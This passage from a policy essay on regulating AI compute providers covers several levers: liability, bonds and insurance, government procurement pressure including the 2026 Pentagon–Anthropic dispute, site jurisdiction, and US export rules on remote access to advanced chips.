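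A neocloud that rents to a handful of AI developers answers to fewer people. Most of the public has never heard of it, so newspapers have less reason to investigate it and consumers have nothing to boycott. Its largest tenant has more influence over it than any public campaign. If that tenant is a well-known AI company, it may insist on good security and legal compliance to protect its own reputation, but this doesn't help if the tenant is the one breaking the rules.

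### Responsible Care

Companies that share a bad reputation sometimes try to repair it together. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices for things like preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

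The codes specified what companies had to manage, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether membership reduced pollution. They took the emissions that about 3,600 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognized its name or brands.

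The members tended to be larger and better known, which fits the argument that such companies have more to lose. They also polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some models more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the members were improving, but apparently not because of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership served partly to make careless companies look careful.

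Later studies found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

Accidents moved in the opposite direction from pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The difference may be because an accident damages the company's own plant and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

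From 2005, members needed certification from outside auditors. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that this had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared the emissions of 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear average effect.

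The American nuclear industry had more success with a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had fewer companies to deal with and a government regulator behind it. Twice, the institute gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then do its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. When an industry has few companies, each one also suffers more from damage to their shared reputation, so it has more reason to help prevent that damage.

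Five hyperscalers could agree on a code for compute operators far more easily than 500 companies could. If the code resembled Responsible Care, they might sign it without changing what they do. It would be more useful if a regulator could inspect members and close their sites, but the regulator would need enough staff to do that.

### Neoclouds' debt

Neoclouds own valuable equipment but owe lenders much of what it is worth. In *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, an account of research by the firm GlobalData, Gibson (2026) explains that they are growing fast and spending far more cash than they bring in. Revenue has more than doubled at CoreWeave and at Nebius, another listed neocloud. But each new site costs a lot before it earns anything, and the companies' net debt has risen sharply since the start of 2026. GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong financial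 backing to merge or sell themselves.

Debt matters because the y in Shavell's formula is what a victim or regulator could collect. Suppose a neocloud buys 40,000 H100s for $1 billion and borrows $900 million of it. If the lenders have first claim on the chips, about $100 million is left for everyone else. The company then has the same incentives as the poorest operator in the table, even though it looks large enough to take the $5 million precaution. A 10% fall in the price of used H100s would leave its owners with nothing to lose.

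A size threshold based on chips would not show which operators have little to lose. Two operators with 40,000 chips each could have very different amounts at stake, and a regulator would have to read their accounts to find out. It might have to do this often, since a neocloud's finances can change within a year.

The neocloud does have future profits to protect. Shavell notes that a firm takes more care if it could also lose its gain from the activity, g, which raises the amount at stake from y to y + g. Nscale's $45 billion contract with Anthropic, for example, would earn it $4.5 billion at a 10% profit margin, which is a strong reason to avoid a shutdown. But those profits are uncertain, and GlobalData analyst Martina Raveni warned that neoclouds may not be able to deliver on their contracts if lenders pull back. An operator that expects to fail anyway has little reason to turn away a suspicious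 customer who pays in advance.

Hyperscalers have other businesses whose profits a court or regulator could reach, so they would have to pay in full for a $1 billion harm. They may also fear losing public contracts. An order to stop renting out chips, however, would take only part of a hyperscaler's income but nearly all of a neocloud's, so the threat of closure may deter a solvent neocloud more than any fine would.

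### Insurance and bonds

Governments often require firms that may be unable to pay for the harm they cause to buy liability insurance, as most American states do for drivers. In the example, the operator with $100 million would have to buy $1 billion of coverage. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. The operator saves $10 million by spending $5 million, so it takes the precaution. It also has to earn enough to cover the expected harm, which discourages it from taking on business that isn't worth the risk.

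This works only if the insurer can tell whether the operator has taken the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured operator saves nothing by being careful. An uninsured operator would at least pay $500,000 for a measure that cut the risk from 2% to 1%, because that would save it $1 million, but a fully insured one would not. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can then make a firm less careful than if it had only its own assets at risk.

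An insurer could fairly easily check some of an operator's precautions, such as locks, encryption and a written procedure for screening customers. It would have more trouble judging whether staff would notice a suspicious job or act on it. It would also have few past losses to base a price on. And a tenant's victims can claim on the policy only if they can trace the harm back to the operator, which may be impossible if the model was stolen.

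Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. This avoids the weaker incentives that come with insurance, and Shavell's 2005 paper finds that it can be the better choice when insurers can't observe how much care firms take. But it excludes some firms whose business is worth more than the harm it risks. The best minimum is therefore always below the full harm, since a firm with assets just short of the full harm already has nearly the right incentives and excluding it would gain little. For compute, a high minimum would remove many neoclouds and leave the market more concentrated.

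A bond is money, or a bank's guarantee of money, that an operator forfeits if it breaks a rule. The letter of credit that the FCC has considered for phone companies would work this way. The operator's other lenders can't claim the money first, so it is available when the regulator needs it. A bank that doubted the operator's finances would charge more for the guarantee or refuse to give one, which would exclude some of the weakest firms.

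A bond can also be smaller than the harm, because the regulator can seize it when a precaution is missing, before any harm occurs. Leaving aside the small saving in expected liability, an operator will pay $5 million for the precaution if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds $5 million. The table shows how large the penalty must be.

| Yearly chance that inspectors notice the missing precaution | Penalty needed to deter |
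|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million |
| 25% | $20 million |
| 10% | $50 million |
| 5% | $100 million |

A $20 million bond could make the operator with $100 million take the same precaution as a hyperscaler, if inspectors would catch it skipping the precaution one year in four. If they would catch it less than one year in twenty, even the threat of losing everything it owned would not deter it.

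## Government as a customer

A government that buys from a compute operator has leverage because it can stop buying. The effect is similar to that of a bond, which works because the operator could lose money it has already set aside. The government can also write conditions into its contracts without a new law. This gives the US government influence over Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all sell it cloud computing, but much less over a neocloud that rents only to AI developers.

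### Conditions, certificates and exclusion

A contract condition can reach well beyond the work the government pays for. From 1965, a presidential order barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment anywhere in their business. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that falsely certifies compliance with a condition may owe three times the government's loss. An employee who reports the lie can collect part of the money. The penalty and the reward make a condition harder to ignore when no inspector is present.

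President Trump revoked the 1965 order in January 2025 and told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. A contract condition on compute could change just as fast. One president might require operators to report large training runs, and the next might drop that requirement and use the same contracts for something unrelated to safety.

Courts have set some limits on what the president can require of contractors. In 2021 President Biden required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and several courts blocked the order because it went beyond the president's power over purchasing. A duty to report tenants' training runs could be challenged on the same grounds. It would be easier to defend in court if the government could tie it to the security of the services it buys.

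The government can also set conditions through certification. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. At the highest of its three levels, a provider must meet about 400 security requirements, pay an outside assessor to test whether it meets them, and keep reporting on its systems. This can cost millions of dollars, which again is hardest for small operators to afford.

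FedRAMP is probably the closest thing the United States has to routine supervision of compute operators. But its assessors check how well a cloud protects government data, not who the other customers are or what those customers are computing. Cloud providers also often serve agencies from separate data centres, so the checks may not cover the ones where developers train models.

The government can also bar a company from new contracts, usually for up to three years. Agencies must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and they may not use exclusion as a punishment. Large suppliers can be barred too. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP, a major supplier of fuel to the military, in November 2012, after the company pleaded guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The suspension lasted until March 2014, though existing contracts continued. The government can replace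 a fuel supplier much more easily than a cloud computing provider.

### How much the clouds depend on federal money

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. They compete for individual orders, worth up to $9 billion in total through 2028. The Pentagon had awarded an earlier contract, worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft alone in 2019, but cancelled it in 2021 after Amazon sued. The intelligence agencies buy cloud computing separately, from the same four companies and IBM.

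None of the four companies publishes its sales to the US government, so any estimate of their dependence is rough. If they earned the full $9 billion evenly over five and a half years, they would receive $1.6 billion a year. The federal government spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on information technology of all kinds. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of this spending goes to the four companies, which is a guess. The revenue figures are for financial years that ended between December 2024 and June 2025.

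| Revenue counted | Four companies' total | Joint cloud contract at $1.6 billion a year | Federal sales of $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing only | $235 billion | 0.7% | 9% |
| Everything they sell | $1.3 trillion | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Even on the larger guess, the four companies would lose less than a tenth of their cloud revenue if every agency left. Their revenue has grown since then, so the share is probably lower now. They would also lose their Pentagon contracts, which banks and hospitals may take as a sign that a cloud is secure. But a hyperscaler could refuse a condition it strongly disliked and remain very profitable.

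### Huawei equipment in American networks

Telecoms companies show what a government can do by pressing a few large firms. American officials feared that China could use network equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, for spying or sabotage, which both companies deny. In 2010 the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had warned AT&T, a large government contractor, against buying from Huawei. The same year the commerce secretary, Gary Locke, called the head of Sprint to raise his concerns, and Sprint excluded both companies from a contract worth billions of dollars. No law banned the equipment, but the largest carriers kept it almost entirely out of their networks.

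Dozens of small carriers, many of them rural, bought network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2020 President Trump signed a law requiring carriers to remove it, and Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse the smaller ones. The FCC approved applications from 85 carriers, The Verge reported, and the cost was far higher than lawmakers had estimated. In 2024 the head of the FCC told Congress that almost 40% of the participants could not afford the work without more money, according to techyes.

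Congress then let the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion, bringing the total to about $5 billion, an average of $59 million per carrier. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the FCC repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies. The public still bore the cost, because auction money normally goes to the Treasury.

Carriers had finished 53 of the programme's 126 projects by June 2026, up from 13 in the report six months earlier (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026). By then the FCC had given 30 carriers more time after a deadline of May 8 (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). Two carriers have sued the government for more than $430 million that they say it still owes them (Broadband Breakfast, *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace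 Money*, 2025).

Price is a good explanation of why small American carriers bought Huawei equipment, but the large ones didn't buy it mainly because of pressure from Washington. Huawei's equipment was cheap, and a rural carrier had little power to bargain with Ericsson or Nokia. AT&T could get a good price from anyone, but that doesn't explain why it avoided Huawei, because Vodafone, BT and Deutsche Telekom could bargain too and they bought a great deal from Huawei.

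The government also had leverage over the small carriers, because many received federal subsidies for rural service. But the FCC did not stop them from spending those subsidies on Huawei equipment until November 2019, nine years after Locke's call to Sprint. Officials could telephone a few chief executives about a concern before writing a rule, but reaching the other carriers took a written rule, an agency to administer it and about $5 billion.

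In 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from contracting with any company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any system, even if the company uses that system only for non-government work. A similar condition could require any cloud provider that sells to an agency to run know-your-customer checks on all its large customers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute tested how hard the government can press a supplier that refuses a condition. The supplier was Anthropic, an AI developer, so the case bears only indirectly on compute operators. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

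American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, FedRAMP certification at the highest level and, from July 2025, a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual promises, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or switch it off.

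In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to include that clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous fighting and surveillance. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

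On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

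Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

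Amazon and Google do business with the military and supply much of Anthropic's compute. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made them cut off a frontier developer. Heim and colleagues wanted operators to be able to cut off developers that lacked a legally required licence, whereas Hegseth ordered the ban over a disagreement about contract terms. Amazon and Google remained among Anthropic's largest suppliers, and the courts soon intervened.

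Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had exceeded its authority under the older of the two laws. She also set aside the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

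The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the newer 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Two of the three judges held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive if it can shape a product in a way that denies the government its use. Anthropic does this when it trains each new version of Claude. The two judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

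Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the think tank AFPI, made a case for the government that doesn't depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. He argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason for stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic's own lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

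Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to do so. The government's appeal of Lin's preliminary injunction was also still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has no legal force.

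Anthropic did not change its position under the pressure. The contract was small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in compute commitments. The larger threat was to its other business. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon may have had more success with other companies. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

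### What carries over to operators

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law would apply even better to a cloud company than to Anthropic. A cloud operator can switch off a customer's servers, which would deny the government a service more directly than training a new model would. It may also enforce terms of use, as Microsoft did against the Israeli unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls. If the customer were the Pentagon, the operator could face the same choice Anthropic did.

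A government can use its purchasing to reward compute operators for checking their tenants, or to punish them for applying their own limits to the government. Which it does depends on what the government of the day wants, so purchasing is an unreliable way to get operators to refuse dangerous work.

The dispute also helps distinguish a lawful condition from coercion. Hegseth published the "any lawful use" clause, applied it to every supplier and limited it to what the Pentagon was buying. A company that disliked it could sell elsewhere. His ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic covered business unrelated to the military, and no statute authorized it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf.

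Locke's call to Sprint is harder to classify as proper or improper pressure. He gave no order, and officials are allowed to share their worries with a company. But Huawei had no chance to respond, and it would have had trouble challenging a phone call in court. When a market has only a few large operators, officials can do more by telephone and need fewer written rules, which makes both proper and improper pressure easier.

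### Microsoft and the difficulty of leaving

A threat to stop buying is credible only if the government could manage without the supplier. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a 2016 Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it work on government ones too.

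In a report published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up by the Department of Homeland Security, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had failed to retire the old key, had not noticed the theft and still did not know how it had happened. The State Department discovered the intrusion using activity logs that Microsoft provided at the time only with a more expensive licence.

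Microsoft kept its place on the Pentagon's joint cloud contract. Within weeks of the report, the Pentagon was considering making its offices upgrade to a more expensive Microsoft licence, and two senators objected that this would deepen the Pentagon's dependence on Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members. That September the government signed a new purchasing agreement with Microsoft that included discounts and a free year of its AI assistant for many federal users.

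Microsoft gave more customers the logs without extra charge and tied part of its executives' pay to security. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's cloud for the Pentagon, and the company ended the practice within days. Officials can evidently get results without cancelling contracts. It is hard to know how much Microsoft acted out of fear of losing federal business, since its private customers were reading the same news.

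Leaving Microsoft would be slow because agencies use it for email, documents and login verification. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but moving millions of employees' Microsoft accounts and the software built around them would probably take years. Microsoft has encouraged this dependence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the company had offered agencies free security upgrades after a hack, expecting them to pay once the trial ended because switching would be so much trouble.

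Government dependence on a supplier can also weaken certification. ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP's reviewers had lacked confidence in the security of a Microsoft cloud service meant for sensitive government work. They approved it anyway in late 2024, partly because agencies were already using it.

The Pentagon has four suppliers on its joint cloud contract partly to avoid relying on one. Having four helps with new projects, which the Pentagon can offer to whichever company accepts its conditions. It helps less with a system that already runs on Microsoft's software, because much of that system would need rebuilding before Google or Amazon could take over.

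## Fixed sites and legal reach

A government can also have power over an operator that sells it nothing. Every data centre is in some country, its parent company is headquartered in one, and its chips depend on technology that a few countries control. Each of these gives a state power over the operator. Supporters of a concentrated market argue that the largest operators can't escape this power, whereas a small one can move its servers to another country by truck.

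### The site, the headquarters and the chips

The country where a data centre stands has the most direct control over it. Its officials approve the building and issue permits for generators, and its grid company supplies the power. Its police can enter the site and its courts can order the electricity cut off, whatever the owner's nationality. Grid access alone can tightly limit new data centres. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator in effect refused to connect new ones around Dublin.

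A country can give orders to the directors of a parent company headquartered there, including orders about sites abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued for more than four years that the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress settled this in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

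The United States has most of the power to regulate operators through their hardware. It claims control over advanced AI chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and one foreign company sells them to another, because the factory uses American technology. It can therefore restrict an operator with no office, assets or customers in the United States. But this control works best on chips the operator has not yet received. When the Commerce Department tightened its policy in May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

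### What it costs to move

AI chips are easier to move than the data centers that house them. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 1,000 H100s weigh around 16 tons, roughly one truckload. But the operator would have difficulty finding another site with enough power and cooling.

The table compares a small and a large operator that a government orders to close. It assumes the small one can rent space in another country within two months, while the large one needs two years to build a new site. Two years is fairly typical for construction, though a grid connection can take much longer. In 2024, the local electricity company in northern Virginia warned that large data centres might wait up to seven years for one. Building costs are based on $12 million per megawatt, a mid-range industry figure, and chip and rental prices are the same as earlier.

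| | 1,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 megawatts | 56 megawatts |
| Cost of the chips | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of building, power and cooling | Usually rented | $670 million |
| Time without a site | 2 months | 2 years |
| Revenue lost in that time | $2.9 million | $1.4 billion |

Moving costs the small operator about 12% of what it paid for its chips. The large operator loses more than it paid for its chips, and it may also be unable to sell the building it leaves. It could avoid losing revenue by finishing the new site before closing the old one, but only if the government let it keep operating for two years.

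Bitcoin mining is the best test of whether operators move. Miners run warehouses of specialized computers, and in spring 2021 more than 40% of the world's mining capacity was in China. The government then banned mining, and around half of the network's computing power disappeared within weeks. By December the computing power had returned to its former level, with much of it in the United States and Kazakhstan. Researchers at Cambridge University found that China's share, which had dropped to zero in their July data, was back to about a fifth by September. Many miners were apparently operating in secret, and some may never have stopped, since they could disguise their location.

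The ban shows that a state can close sites quickly, but that the compute can soon be running elsewhere. Relocating would be harder for AI operators than it was for miners, because mining machines work independently and tolerate crude buildings, while a training cluster needs fast networking and the newest chips need liquid cooling.

An operator with large sites is hard to relocate, even if the company itself is small. A neocloud with a single 56-megawatt campus is as fixed as any hyperscaler and has nowhere else to send its customers. A hyperscaler with data centres in dozens of countries can serve many of its customers from another site. One country's threat to close a data centre may therefore worry the neocloud more.

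A government has little power over a fixed site before it is built. A foreign investor can demand good terms while it is choosing between countries, but its position weakens once it has spent the money. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Data centres fit the pattern only partly, because their operators have to replace the chips every few years and can put the new ones in another country.

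A large business at home makes it harder for a company to move its headquarters abroad. The AI cloud company Nebius was once the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. It took more than two years after the invasion of Ukraine to cut its ties with Russia, finally selling its Russian businesses in 2024 for about $5 billion, at a steep discount that Moscow required. A start-up with a rented office and no other business could reincorporate abroad in weeks. Governments can counter such moves by looking at where the ultimate parent company is based, as the American chip rules do.

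No operator, large or small, can easily do without American-controlled hardware. Google's TPUs are also under American control, because an American company designs them. A small operator has a better chance of getting by on second-hand or smuggled chips, because it needs only a few hundred and may never need to buy more. A hyperscaler that lost its supply would fall behind within a year.

### The diffusion rule

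Before 2026, the United States was already treating operators differently depending on where they were headquartered. In October 2024, it began letting data centres abroad apply for advance approval to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, as *Export license exception expanded* explains. Operators first had to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. It also covered the weights of some advanced models.

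Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorization to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo needed an authorization for specified locations, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. A holder of the single authorization had to keep at least three-quarters of its total AI compute in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other one country. A regulator can check percentages like these for a few hyperscalers, but they would mean little for an operator with one site.

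A separate exception for small purchases let a buyer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year. The limit was 26.9 million units of "total processing performance," according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This left companies unsure whether the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed a licence to receive advanced chips. BIS confirmed a year later, on May 31, 2026, that it did. The requirement had applied since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

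### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company could still rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

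BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data centre, "wherever located", will use them to give significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials decide applications case by case.

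The duty can also pass from the supplier to the operator. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips arrive, the owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking who owns a customer.

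Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network, are exempt. Heim and colleagues found that an operator can't tell from its technical data what a customer is training on, so it may have trouble policing this exemption.

The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because chips that never leave the country are not exports. If so, a Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia without the licence it would need in Malaysia. American officials have all three holds over an American operator's site in Virginia, but this rule gives them no information about its customers.

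### A threshold of about 760 chips

Computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

1,978 × 8 = 15,824 and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That many H100s cost about $19 million and draw just over 1 megawatt, so they would fit in a building that wouldn't stand out in electricity records or satellite images.

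By the standards of frontier training, 760 H100s provide little compute. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. They would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A threshold near the frontier would be easier to enforce, but a customer could avoid the threshold by dividing its work between sites.

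The rule partly addresses this problem by counting "linked data centres" together. These are sites connected by a network to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator has three sites, each renting 300 H100s to Chinese companies. Each site provides 4.7 million units, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined total is 14.2 million, and the operator needs a licence.

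Hyperscalers build their clouds as linked systems, so this affects them more than small operators. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would give it 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold and enough to run a trained model for many users, yet apparently none of the operators would need a licence. Ten such operators would be easier to find in a fragmented market.

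### The exclusion for American companies

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up in China. The Commerce secretary can add more countries.

Chips for a company that is based in the United States or has an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The restriction on Chinese customers still applies, so Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese developer for training.

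The exclusion depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of its size. An American neocloud that opened last week qualifies, but Britain's Nscale does not, despite its large contract with Anthropic. Officials seem to care more about being able to summon a company's executives and seize its assets than about having few operators to oversee, since they could have excused the largest operators from any country. American law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate export violations, and prosecutors can use that threat far more easily against someone in Seattle than someone in Jakarta.

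The government may also have had commercial reasons. BIS (2026) announced the rule with a commitment to spread American technology around the world, and the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. It will probably also favour large operators, since the hyperscalers are the American companies most able to build in these five countries.

Whoever ships or transfers the chips files the monthly reports, which give BIS sales records that could help it identify smaller American operators in these countries.

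### Effects in Southeast Asia

The rule had an effect abroad before it was in force. On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had a lot to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that rely on Chinese customers are now at risk.

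By early December, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put related loans on hold. These are early figures from a single firm, and some of the business may resume once operators have licences.

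Control over the supply of chips evidently gives regulators leverage over foreign operators, including small ones, as long as they still need chips. It also gives them leverage over foreign governments. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of export controls could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the export system, so Malaysia has a reason to police its own data centres.

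Once chips have left legal channels, American officials have much less influence. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be over a million chips if they were all H100s. The United States has meanwhile opened a legal route for some chips. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, provided the seller meets certain conditions (BIS 2026). The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so officials may let a Chinese company buy a chip while refusing to let that company rent the same model abroad.

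### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Legal authority over a site is useful only if officials are prepared to use it. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to build Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. The local grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

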